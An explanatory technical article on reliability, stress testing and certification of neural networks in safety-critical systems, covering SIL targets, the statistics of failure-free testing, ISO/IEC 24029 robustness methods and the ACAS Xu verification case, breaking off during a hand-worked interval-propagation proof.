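# Stress Testing, Fault Tolerance and Certification of AI in Critical Applications

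## Faults, failures and the arithmetic of reliability

Stress testing, fault tolerance and certification are ways of showing that a machine will keep working, or at least stop safely, when something goes wrong. They are used in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, where a malfunction can kill people. A stress test puts the machine under conditions harsher or rarer than normal use. Fault tolerance is the machine's ability to keep delivering correct service while part of it is faulty. In certification, a third party checks a product or an organisation against stated requirements and issues a written certificate if it passes.

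The same industries now want to use artificial intelligence, usually neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted to fit examples. The older methods apply only in part, because engineers developed them for parts that wear out and programs that people write line by line. As with ordinary software, testing alone also cannot demonstrate reliability as high as these industries demand.

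### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, mostly following the definitions that Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

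Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in a flight computer's memory, making the stored altitude wrong. The flipped bit is the fault, and the wrong altitude is the error. If the autopilot reads that altitude and pitches the aircraft down, the autopilot has failed.

The chain from fault to error to failure often breaks before the failure. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, like a bug in a routine the program has not yet called. An error can disappear because the program overwrites the bad value before using it. Designers also break the chain on purpose with redundancy, building in more parts than the job needs so that the system survives the loss of one. Whether something counts as an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A broken altitude sensor has failed as a sensor, but for the aircraft its wrong reading is only an error, and a second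 sensor may keep that error from causing the aircraft to fail.

Some failures are much better than others. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish failures that come with a warning from those that don't, and call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

A designer has to choose which faults a system should tolerate, because it is impossible to design against faults in general. Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, which would give 256 combinations, and find 31 of them likely. The designer picks from these and writes down a fault model, which lists the faults assumed possible and where, how often and for how long they occur. Any claim that the system tolerates faults covers only those on the list, which may leave out a kind of fault that later turns up.

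### Faults with a rate and faults without one

The ILO Encyclopaedia distinguishes physical faults, such as wear and tear that strikes at random times, from systematic faults, such as a mistake in the specification that makes a device fail under one particular combination of inputs. A manufacturer cannot predict which chip will suffer a physical fault, also called a random hardware fault, but it can estimate the failure rate by, for example, running ten thousand chips for a year and counting the failures. If the parts of a redundant system fail independently, an engineer can multiply their individual failure probabilities to get the much smaller probability that they all fail.

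By contrast, a systematic failure follows deterministically from its cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures, according to the definition that the reliability engineer Rausand adopts for his lectures in *Reliability of Safety Systems*. Replacing the unit with a fresh copy does not help, because the copy has the same fault. Adding identical spares does not help either, because they all receive the same input and fail on it together. This is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail from one shared cause.

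Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and is, in a sense, simply correct or incorrect. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains why. Inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and some of them trigger a bug, so from outside the failures look like random events. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its environment, and moving the program somewhere else changes the rate even if the code stays the same.

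The chip that runs a trained network suffers random hardware faults like any other chip. The network itself resembles software, because its weights do not age and a blind spot recurs whenever its trigger does. But a reviewer can ask what each line of a braking controller is for, while a network has no line-by-line specification. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is largely why engineers train a network to recognize one. The training examples stand in for the missing specification, and a gap in them is a fault that no reviewer will find in the code.

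So a network can miss a pedestrian even when every chip works, the code runs as written and the weights are exactly the ones that training produced. Avizienis and colleagues' definitions are broad enough to include such failures. They accept that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable, and that people may recognise the failure only from its consequences and may dispute it. This is an awkward exception in the theory for conventional software, but it is the usual kind of failure for trained networks.

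Failures are even harder to trace in larger AI systems. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, although no single component seems to have failed. They conclude that a reliability claim about AI is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence covers only the exact configuration tested, so after a change of model, prompt or connected tool, engineers have to retest whatever the change affects.

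### How reliable is reliable enough

The most general set of targets comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. A typical example is a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system, in which a sensor detects rising pressure and a computer closes a valve. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). To choose a level, engineers compare the plant's estimated risk without the shutdown system to the risk they are willing to tolerate. Each factor of ten between the two raises the required level by roughly one.

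There are two scales, because some systems wait for an emergency and others are in control all the time.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Only dangerous failures count here. If a shutdown system closes the valve for no reason, that is a nuisance, but the failure is safe.

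These numbers apply to random hardware faults, for which engineers can calculate a probability. For systematic faults, the standard instead prescribes development practices that get stricter as the level rises. The term "SIL 3 software" therefore refers to the practices used to develop the software, not to a measured failure rate.

Civil aviation uses a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this figure to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it derives from an overall objective of less than one accident per ten million hours from all systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about a hundred conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the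 overall rate. The target therefore depends on a round number. Regulators call such an event "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, explains as not expected during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini translate the target into a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft suffers one such failure in 30 years. They did not think the target absurdly strict, and it seems reasonable to ask of each critical system, since an aircraft has many. They also note that the FAA guidance of the time excluded software faults from the figure. The FAA has since replaced that guidance with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is also advisory, and a manufacturer may propose another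 way of showing compliance.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs a system n times and it never fails. How bad could it still be?

Assume that every run fails with the same probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of getting through all n without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. The usual convention is to find the p at which the clean record has only a 5% chance of happening, and to treat anything larger as ruled out:

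(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 1%. The confidence level describes the procedure. If the true probability were higher than that, a tester would see 300 runs without a failure less than one time in twenty.

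The same calculation applies to hours of operation as to runs. After T hours without a failure, the upper bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/T, so supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to accumulate them.

Accepting lower confidence barely helps, since even 50% confidence requires about 700 million hours of testing. If the system fails once during testing, the requirement for 95% confidence rises to roughly 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then repair the fault, the result is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the system for a long time again.

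Testing can demonstrate the less strict targets in IEC 61508. For a system that acts on demand, the least strict SIL 4 target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which might be feasible on a good test bench. Targets for continuous operation are much harder to demonstrate. The least strict SIL 1 target takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with a hundred units running in parallel, and the least strict SIL 4 target takes 300 million hours, or 34,000 years on one unit.

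### What two papers concluded in 1993

Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then considered possible shortcuts. One is to fit a curve to the failure rate as testers remove bugs, and extrapolate. They tried this on a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Another shortcut is to have several teams write the program separately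 and combine their outputs by vote, but the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and checking that at such low rates takes just as long. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify software reliability when the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by a different method. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. On their model, the probability that the system survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the observer should therefore give it an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the next million. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the failure-free run.

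A development method's track record gives only limited assurance that the method will succeed again. If it has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that it succeeds next time, so after ten straight successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

Long debugging does not show that software is very reliable either, because testers find the frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Very reliable software may still exist, but they argue that its makers would not know they had built it until it had been used a great deal.

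Butler and Finelli worked out some exceptions. Test time rises with the number of inputs a system handles per hour, and a flight control system takes ten or more per second. If a system received one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, likewise holds that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) protested that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although many who cited them assumed they had. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubts were instead about the test equipment and the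 method of deciding whether each answer was right.

These corrections are fair, but they help least in the applications where AI is most attractive. The reliability arithmetic is unfavourable for a network that reads camera images many times a second, and deciding whether each of its answers was right is a large job in itself.

### When the tests do not resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of situations as real use. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that reliability measured in one environment does not transfer to another, and they knew of no method for converting between the two.

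For this reason a claim has to name an operating domain, the conditions and inputs in which the system is meant to work. For a delivery robot that might be dry pavements in daylight. A clean record inside the domain does not support a claim about rain. The tests also need to reflect how often each situation occurs within the domain. If one encounter in ten thousand involves a wheelchair and the test set contains no wheelchairs, a million clean tests provide no evidence about how the robot handles them. Repeating a test on a deterministic network adds no evidence either, so showing it the same thousand images a thousand times counts as only a thousand trials.

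Stress tests deliberately break the assumption, so the rule of three does not apply to them and passing one does not produce a reliability estimate. This hardly matters for a steel beam, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, and the test gives the engineer a safety margin. Software lacks this continuity. It fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so Littlewood and Strigini rate stress testing as much more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability.

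Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults into a system to measure their effects, shows how often a given fault leads to a failure. To get a failure rate, one must multiply this by how often the fault occurs, which is usually known for random hardware faults. Rausand defines diagnostic coverage as the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that its self-tests detect. If a chip has one dangerous failure per million hours and fault injection shows coverage of 99%, one undetected dangerous failure per hundred million hours remains, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The same calculation cannot be done for a gap in the training data, because nobody knows how often the system will encounter inputs that fall in that gap.

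### Standards and certificates

Regulators still have to decide what may fly. They rely on conformity assessment, in which the maker or a third party checks whether a product or organisation meets stated requirements, usually taken from a standard. A certificate records that the product or organisation passed a third party's check. How much we can infer from it about failures in service depends on the requirements.

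Certification requirements for airborne software were mostly about process. According to the industry guidance of the time, as quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so the guidance set no numerical requirement. Certification therefore relied on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini summed up the position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

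In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished system. They also reported that two groups rejected their remedy. Some respected practitioners thought probabilities for design faults were a dangerous self-delusion, while others used the infeasibility argument to defend the existing rules. Littlewood and Strigini replied to both that preferring one set of practices to another already implies a belief about which leads to fewer accidents, and that such a belief is a probability even if nobody writes it down. This seems right. Ashmore adds a practical concern that where people could measure reliability, merely following the standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

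In the 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini treat good practice as evidence that a program may be perfect, because it aims to remove every bug, but as poor evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Perfection is at least conceivable for a small shutdown program, but hardly anyone expects it of a network that recognises pedestrians, so evidence of good practice is much less useful there.

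Another option is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let assessors assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, which pushes a plant that needs greater reliability towards separate protection mechanisms. But the pressure is towards stricter requirements. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's twenty years earlier.

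## ISO/IEC 24029: what the robustness standards ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks, meaning their ability to keep performing well when inputs or conditions change. The documents come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A carmaker might use them to test whether its pedestrian detector still works in fog or with a dirty lens, and to report the results.

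Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods and sets no requirements. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023), is an international standard. It covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a given property, produce a counterexample, or end without an answer. Part 3, a draft with the same title as Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical methods, which draw conclusions from samples. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. In September, StandICT.eu, a European project on digital standards, still listed it as a draft. No final edition seems to have appeared since, so the wording may change.

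In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Some of the most useful practices in the series are only recommendations.

In the general procedure set out in Part 1, a team states its robustness goals and metrics, writes a test protocol, runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the network has met the goals. The goals have to be specific. A goal such as "robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague, because the same network could pass or fail depending on which inputs the testers pick. The tests can be statistical, formal or empirical. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on expert judgement, so another team may not be able to reproduce the results. ISO/IEC acknowledges that none of these methods assesses robustness as a whole, and that evaluators have to combine several partial indicators.

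### Describing the domain

Part 2 defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. For a face detector, the attributes might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face visible. For a system that reads text, one attribute might be the maximum sentence length. The standard requires clearly defined attributes and recommends bounding them.

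Testers make new inputs by changing the attributes of existing ones, for example by shrinking a photographed face, and they need the bounds to know how much to change them. A proof also needs the bounds to define the set of inputs it covers.

A bounded domain can still be very large. For example, there are up to 256³ⁿ different colour images with n pixels. Bounds also leave much of the domain undescribed. An engineer can write "visibility of at least 100 metres", but that doesn't specify what the streets, coats and pushchairs in the fog will look like. The attributes therefore supply only part of the specification that a trained network lacks.

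Part 3 separates unusual conditions inside the domain from conditions outside it. If a speech recogniser is meant for German as spoken in Germany, a cheap microphone or background chatter is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. Testing it on Austrian German shows users what to expect if they try it there, but doesn't imply that it was designed for Austrians.

A change in the mix of inputs also counts as outside. Suppose the recogniser gets 98% of women's sentences right and 90% of men's. Its score is 94% when men and women speak equal numbers of sentences, but falls to 91.6% when men speak 80% of them, although it handles each sentence as before.

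### Four properties

The first property in Part 2 is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. For example, if a network correctly labels a photograph as a car, a team might check that it still does so when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to five degrees. Or the team can ask how far the photograph can be rotated before the label changes.

A proof of this kind is local because it covers every rotation of that one photograph within the limit, but no other photograph. A global property holds for all valid inputs. Global properties are easier to state when each input has a plain meaning. In an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for example, engineers can give a valid range for each distance and speed. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so teams that work with images mostly verify local properties.

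Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes, and it suits networks that output a number. If a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, an engineer might require that a 10% change in brightness never moves the estimate by more than half a metre. According to a confusing note to the published definition, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. The draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2022) described sensitivity the opposite way, as responding to informative changes, so the published version looks like an editing mistake.

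Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most. A team might check that a network recognises vehicles mainly from pixels on the vehicle, such as the wheels, and not from the road. This can catch a network that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. But experts may disagree about which reasons are acceptable, and ISO/IEC suggests they could settle it by a vote. Part 3 adds that each analysis is valid for only one input and that generalising from it amplifies the bias of whoever interprets it.

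Reachability is about whether a sequence of a network's decisions can ever lead to a forbidden state, such as two aircraft colliding. This is the closest of the four to what a passenger cares about, but the answer depends on a model of how the environment responds to the network's decisions. ISO/IEC warns that testers who use sampling can miss some of the sequences that lead to a forbidden state, and that it is hard to estimate how likely the missed ones are.

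None of this guarantees that the network's outputs are correct, because a network that labels every image "car" is perfectly stable. Part 1 notes that stability and robustness can each exist without the other, but it still treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness.

### From inception to retirement

Part 2 covers the use of formal methods in design, verification, deployment and operation. Part 3 covers the whole life of the network, from the first plans to retirement:

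| Stage | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify and document the robustness objectives and metrics; set and justify thresholds | Work from the domain down to the disturbances the network will meet, and describe their type, variability and intensity |
| Design and development | Describe the data; set thresholds for new risks and any left open at inception | |
| Verification and validation | Cover as much of the domain as possible; test each part against its threshold; test disturbances separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the content of the test data independent of the training data, as far as is practical |
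| Deployment | When assessing a change of number format or software, account for each changed operation and any reordered calculations | Check statistically that such changes have not broken a threshold |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect data representative of actual use and retest against the same thresholds | |
| Continuous validation, if the network keeps learning | Test each updated network on both the old and the new data, and keep the results | |
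| Re-evaluation, if planned | Repeat the original verification and validation; document how the network and the domain have changed | Use several data sets that represent current use |
| Retirement | | Run a final assessment, which can help the designers of a successor |

The deployment row exists because engineers often train a network with high-precision numbers and then convert them to lower precision so that the network runs on a small chip. The rounding can change the answer for an input near a decision boundary, so the deployed network may not behave exactly like the one that passed the tests.

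The requirement to test each part of the domain separately is also useful, because a detector that works well by day and badly at night can have a good average score if most of the test images were taken in daytime.

Retesting in operation is probably the most demanding duty. The organisation chooses how often to retest, in line with its risk assessment. To measure accuracy, someone must also determine the correct answers for field data.

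### Measuring a drop in performance

The simplest measure in Part 3 is the drop in performance. Testers measure performance the same way in normal and difficult conditions, then subtract the second result from the first.

Suppose a detector decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. It is right for 96% of images in clear weather and 91% in fog, a drop of five percentage points. The detector counts as robust to fog if the manufacturer had set the limit for this drop at six points, but not if the limit was four.

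A drop of five points can also understate the change, because the share of wrong answers has more than doubled, from 4% to 9%. And accuracy doesn't distinguish a missed pedestrian from a false alarm. If one image in ten contains a pedestrian, a network could miss nine pedestrians out of ten and still be right for 91% of images. Part 1 describes better metrics for such cases, including the share of pedestrians that the network finds and a table that breaks the mistakes down by type. But the organisation chooses the metric as well as the limit.

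The measured drop also has a sampling error of about two points either way, with 1,000 images of each kind, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from three to seven points. We can't tell from these data whether it is below six or above four. Part 1 includes an appropriate statistical test in the decision. The rule in Part 3 seems worse, because it simply compares the measured drop with the threshold.

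Finally, Part 3 requires fog to be the main difference between the two sets of images. If the clear images come from summer afternoons and the foggy ones from winter mornings, poor light may cause some of the drop in performance. Testers can avoid this by using pairs of images that differ only in the fog. That usually means adding artificial fog to clear images, which may not resemble real fog.

### Counting failures under a chosen disturbance

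If testers understand a disturbance well enough to generate it, they can apply it to many inputs and count how often the network fails. ISO/IEC takes its examples from CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for testing language software. One test imitates typos by swapping neighbouring letters, and the output should stay the same. Another adds a positive phrase to the end of a text, and the network's confidence that the text is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.

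Testers don't need to know the right answer for either test, so they can run thousands of them with little effort. But a network passes the typo test if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

Suppose testers add random sensor noise to 3,000 images and the network never changes its answer. By the rule of three, they can say with 95% confidence that the noise would change its answer for less than 0.1% of such images. This bound holds only for images from the same source with noise from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover stronger noise, fog or a scratched lens.

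The trials also need to be independent. If the testers added 100 noise patterns to each of 30 photographs, they tested only 30 scenes, and the network could still be vulnerable on about 10% of scenes. Even with 3,000 separate scenes, the rate could still be 0.1%. For a camera taking ten equally noisy frames a second, that would mean a changed answer every 100 seconds on average.

The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose noise at random. For this case, Part 3 proposes that testers set a maximum size for the change to each input, use an algorithm to search for changes that fool the network, and report how often the search succeeds. A low success rate is stronger evidence of robustness when the algorithm is good, because a weak one might miss changes that a better one would find.

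### Estimating very rare violations

If a network fails on one noisy image in a billion, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss the failure. For such cases, ISO/IEC refers to two papers, Webb et al. (2019) and Tit et al. (2021), on estimating small probabilities by deliberately generating rare events.

Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The testers need a score for how close the network is to a mistake, such as its confidence in the best wrong answer minus its confidence in the right one. The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

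1. Draw 1,000 noisy versions of an image and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
2. Copy those 100 and alter the copies slightly, in keeping with the original noise distribution, until there are 1,000 again. Reject any alteration that takes the score below the cut-off.
3. Keep the best 100 of these, and repeat.

Each round reaches a set of inputs about a tenth as likely as the one before. If it takes nine rounds to reach mistakes, their probability is about 10⁻⁹. Plain random testing would need about three billion failure-free trials to support a bound that low.

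Tit and colleagues also simulate rare events, but treat local robustness as a hypothesis test. The network counts as locally robust if its estimated probability of failure is below a critical level, which the organisation again sets in advance.

Such a result is a probability per noisy copy of one image, for noise that the testers chose, so it is not comparable with aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. As with fault injection, converting it into a failure rate would require knowing how often each kind of scene and noise occurs. The search can also miss a small pocket of mistakes among inputs with low scores, because the early rounds may discard every sample near it.

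Under the same heading, ISO/IEC lists two measures of a network's uncertainty. Entropy is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Part 3 treats low values of either as a sign of robustness, but they are weak evidence because a network can consistently assign high probability to a wrong answer.

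### Measures for comparing networks

For two other measures, ISO/IEC recommends using the results only to compare networks, not as an absolute assessment of any one of them.

The first, which the draft calls a separability metric, estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's decision. Suppose the right answer scores 0.6 higher than the runner-up, and that lead can shrink by at most 3 for each unit of change in the input. Then no change smaller than 0.2 can flip the decision. The true maximum rate is hard to find, so the method that Part 3 cites, by Xiong and Zhang (2022), estimates it with extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to predict the worst flood in a century from shorter records. If the estimated rate is too low, the method overstates how large a change is safe. It therefore gives only an estimate of a lower bound, which is much weaker than a proven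 one.

The other measure is curvature. It is based on the assumption that realistic inputs lie on a relatively simple surface within the huge space of possible inputs. The network maps that surface to a surface of outputs, and the argument is that a flatter output surface means a more robust network. A team choosing between two designs could reasonably prefer the one with lower curvature, but no curvature value corresponds to an acceptable number of missed pedestrians.

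### Can sampling explore the entire input space?

Comparing statistical methods with formal verification, ISO/IEC writes that the statistical ones are not sound, meaning they give no guarantee, "but can explore the entire input space and provide counter-examples". Taken literally, this is false for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, each with three colour values that can take 256 levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷.

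The sentence may mean only that sampling can reach any part of the space, while a local proof covers only the neighbourhood of one example. That is true if the sampling distribution gives every part some chance, but a finite sample can still miss a region. If the network fails in a region that the distribution picks one time in a million, 3,000 samples have about a 0.3% chance of hitting it. Sampling uniformly from all possible images wouldn't help, since almost all of them look like static. Testers therefore sample from realistic images and disturbances, and they explore only those that their chosen distribution makes reasonably likely.

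The rest of the series is more careful. The introduction to Part 3 describes the input space of such networks as hard to explore exhaustively. In Part 1, ISO/IEC doubts that tests can vary the inputs enough to provide any guarantee of performance. The claim about counterexamples is still sound, because one failure found by sampling refutes a claim that the network never fails.

### Who sets the threshold

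Part 3 contains no numerical thresholds, so the organisation has to set its own for the performance drop, the failure count and the probability of violation before the assessment. It bases them on the task, the domain, the context and existing good practice.

In IEC 61508, by contrast, the required reliability depends on how much risk the safety system has to remove. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 requires organisations to identify and evaluate risks to robustness, but it has no rule for choosing between a limit of four points and one of six based on the severity of an accident. A manufacturer could set a limit of 20 points, write down a justification and pass. The word "robust" in a test report therefore means little unless the report also gives the threshold.

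The document leaves the number open because it has to cover speech recognisers, heart monitors and self-driving cars, and no single limit would make sense for all of them. A regulator or an industry body could set limits for one kind of product, but the series doesn't depend on anyone doing so.

Part 3 also lets a team that set no threshold at inception set one during development, in light of the network's baseline performance. By then the developers have some idea of what the network can achieve, so it is tempting to choose a limit that it will meet. The flowchart in Part 1 also lets a team that misses its objectives go back and modify its metrics. This is sensible during development, when a failed test may reveal that the metric was a poor one, but it would defeat the purpose of a final assessment.

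### The case for the series

Requiring an organisation to write down the domain, the disturbances and the thresholds before testing is an improvement, even if it chooses the thresholds itself. Otherwise a manufacturer can run many tests, publish only the favourable results and call the network robust without saying what it is robust to. Doctors who run clinical trials commit to their main outcome in advance for much the same reason. For the contents of a test protocol, Part 1 refers to the standard for clinical investigations of medical devices.

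A written plan also gives outsiders something specific to dispute, even if they don't understand how the network works inside. A city buying driverless buses can notice that the list of disturbances includes fog but not snow, or ask why the limit is six points. If the buses later run in worse weather than the plan assumed, the operator can't easily claim that the tests covered it.

### What the series leaves out

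Part 1's definition of robustness covers "any circumstances", and a note explains that this does not exclude hardware failure, but the document mainly deals with input changes. Part 3 comes closest to addressing hardware in its deployment advice, which concerns changes engineers make on purpose. Neither part has a method for finding out what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in one of the network's weights.

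The series also has no method for assessing redundancy. For example, it doesn't help an engineer estimate how often two networks running in parallel will make the same mistake.

The series also does not produce a failure rate for a whole system. Under Part 3, a system can achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as detecting unfamiliar conditions and handing control to a human operator. In that case, testers measure how reliably the system detects those conditions. They do not measure whether the operator then reacts in time or whether the brakes work, because those depend on the rest of the system.

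The committee is addressing some of these subjects in other projects. In June 2026, ISO listed separate unfinished projects on the reliability of AI systems, their resilience, and functional safety, the field IEC 61508 belongs to. It also listed a draft framework for developing conformity assessment schemes for AI. ISO/IEC 24029 has no certification scheme of its own. Auditors do issue certificates for the AI management systems standard, which covers how an organisation runs its AI work.

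## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu steers drones away from other aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that also includes a version for airliners. Researchers have built a neural-network prototype of its turning logic, and this prototype has become the standard test case for formal verification. It is suitable because it is small and its few inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can easily state global properties for it.

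### From a table to 45 networks

The original system uses a table of scores, not a neural network. Its designers computed a score in advance for every manoeuvre in every situation. Once a second, the flight computer looks up the current situation in the table and picks the manoeuvre with the best score.

Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Of the five advisories, "clear of conflict" means that the drone can carry on. The other four are weak left and weak right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

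The table is too big for the computers in many aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table holds five scores for each of 120 million situations and takes up more than 2 GB, even after the designers reduced it by a factor of 180. Older certified hardware could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

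In 2016, Julian and colleagues first trained a single network to imitate the table. It needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They later divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of nine values of the vertical time and five possible previous advisories, and trained a small network on each part. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. Only one network has to run in a given situation, so the 45 networks are about as fast as the table.

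In simulation, the first array was less safe than the table, with near mid-air collisions in 1.85 of every 10,000 encounters compared to 1.47. One cause was a sharp jump in the table's scores, which the networks smoothed over. Julian and colleagues removed the jump from the training data and had the flight software add it back by formula. After this and another change to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, about the same as the table's.

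Those figures come from 10 million simulated encounters, and Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour everywhere. A proof can also cover the inputs between the tested points.

### Two of the properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the networks should have. In its version, the advisory with the lowest score is selected.

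Property 3 covers head-on encounters in which both aircraft are fast and the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In every such encounter, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Property 8 concerns consistency between successive advisories. It applies when the two aircraft are far apart vertically, the intruder is behind the drone and flying in roughly the same direction, and the previous advisory was weak left. The network should then either continue with weak left or output "clear of conflict".

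### A proof by hand

The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with two such neurons is enough to show how a proof works:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Let x be the intruder's sideways position, from −1 (one mile to the left) to 1 (one mile to the right). The output y is then its sideways distance. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

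The simplest method is interval propagation, which pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so −x does too.
2. The ReLUs cut off the negative part, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is true but too loose to prove the property. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent, even though both depend on the same input. It therefore allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The failed proof doesn't mean the property is false, because no actual input gives an output of 2.

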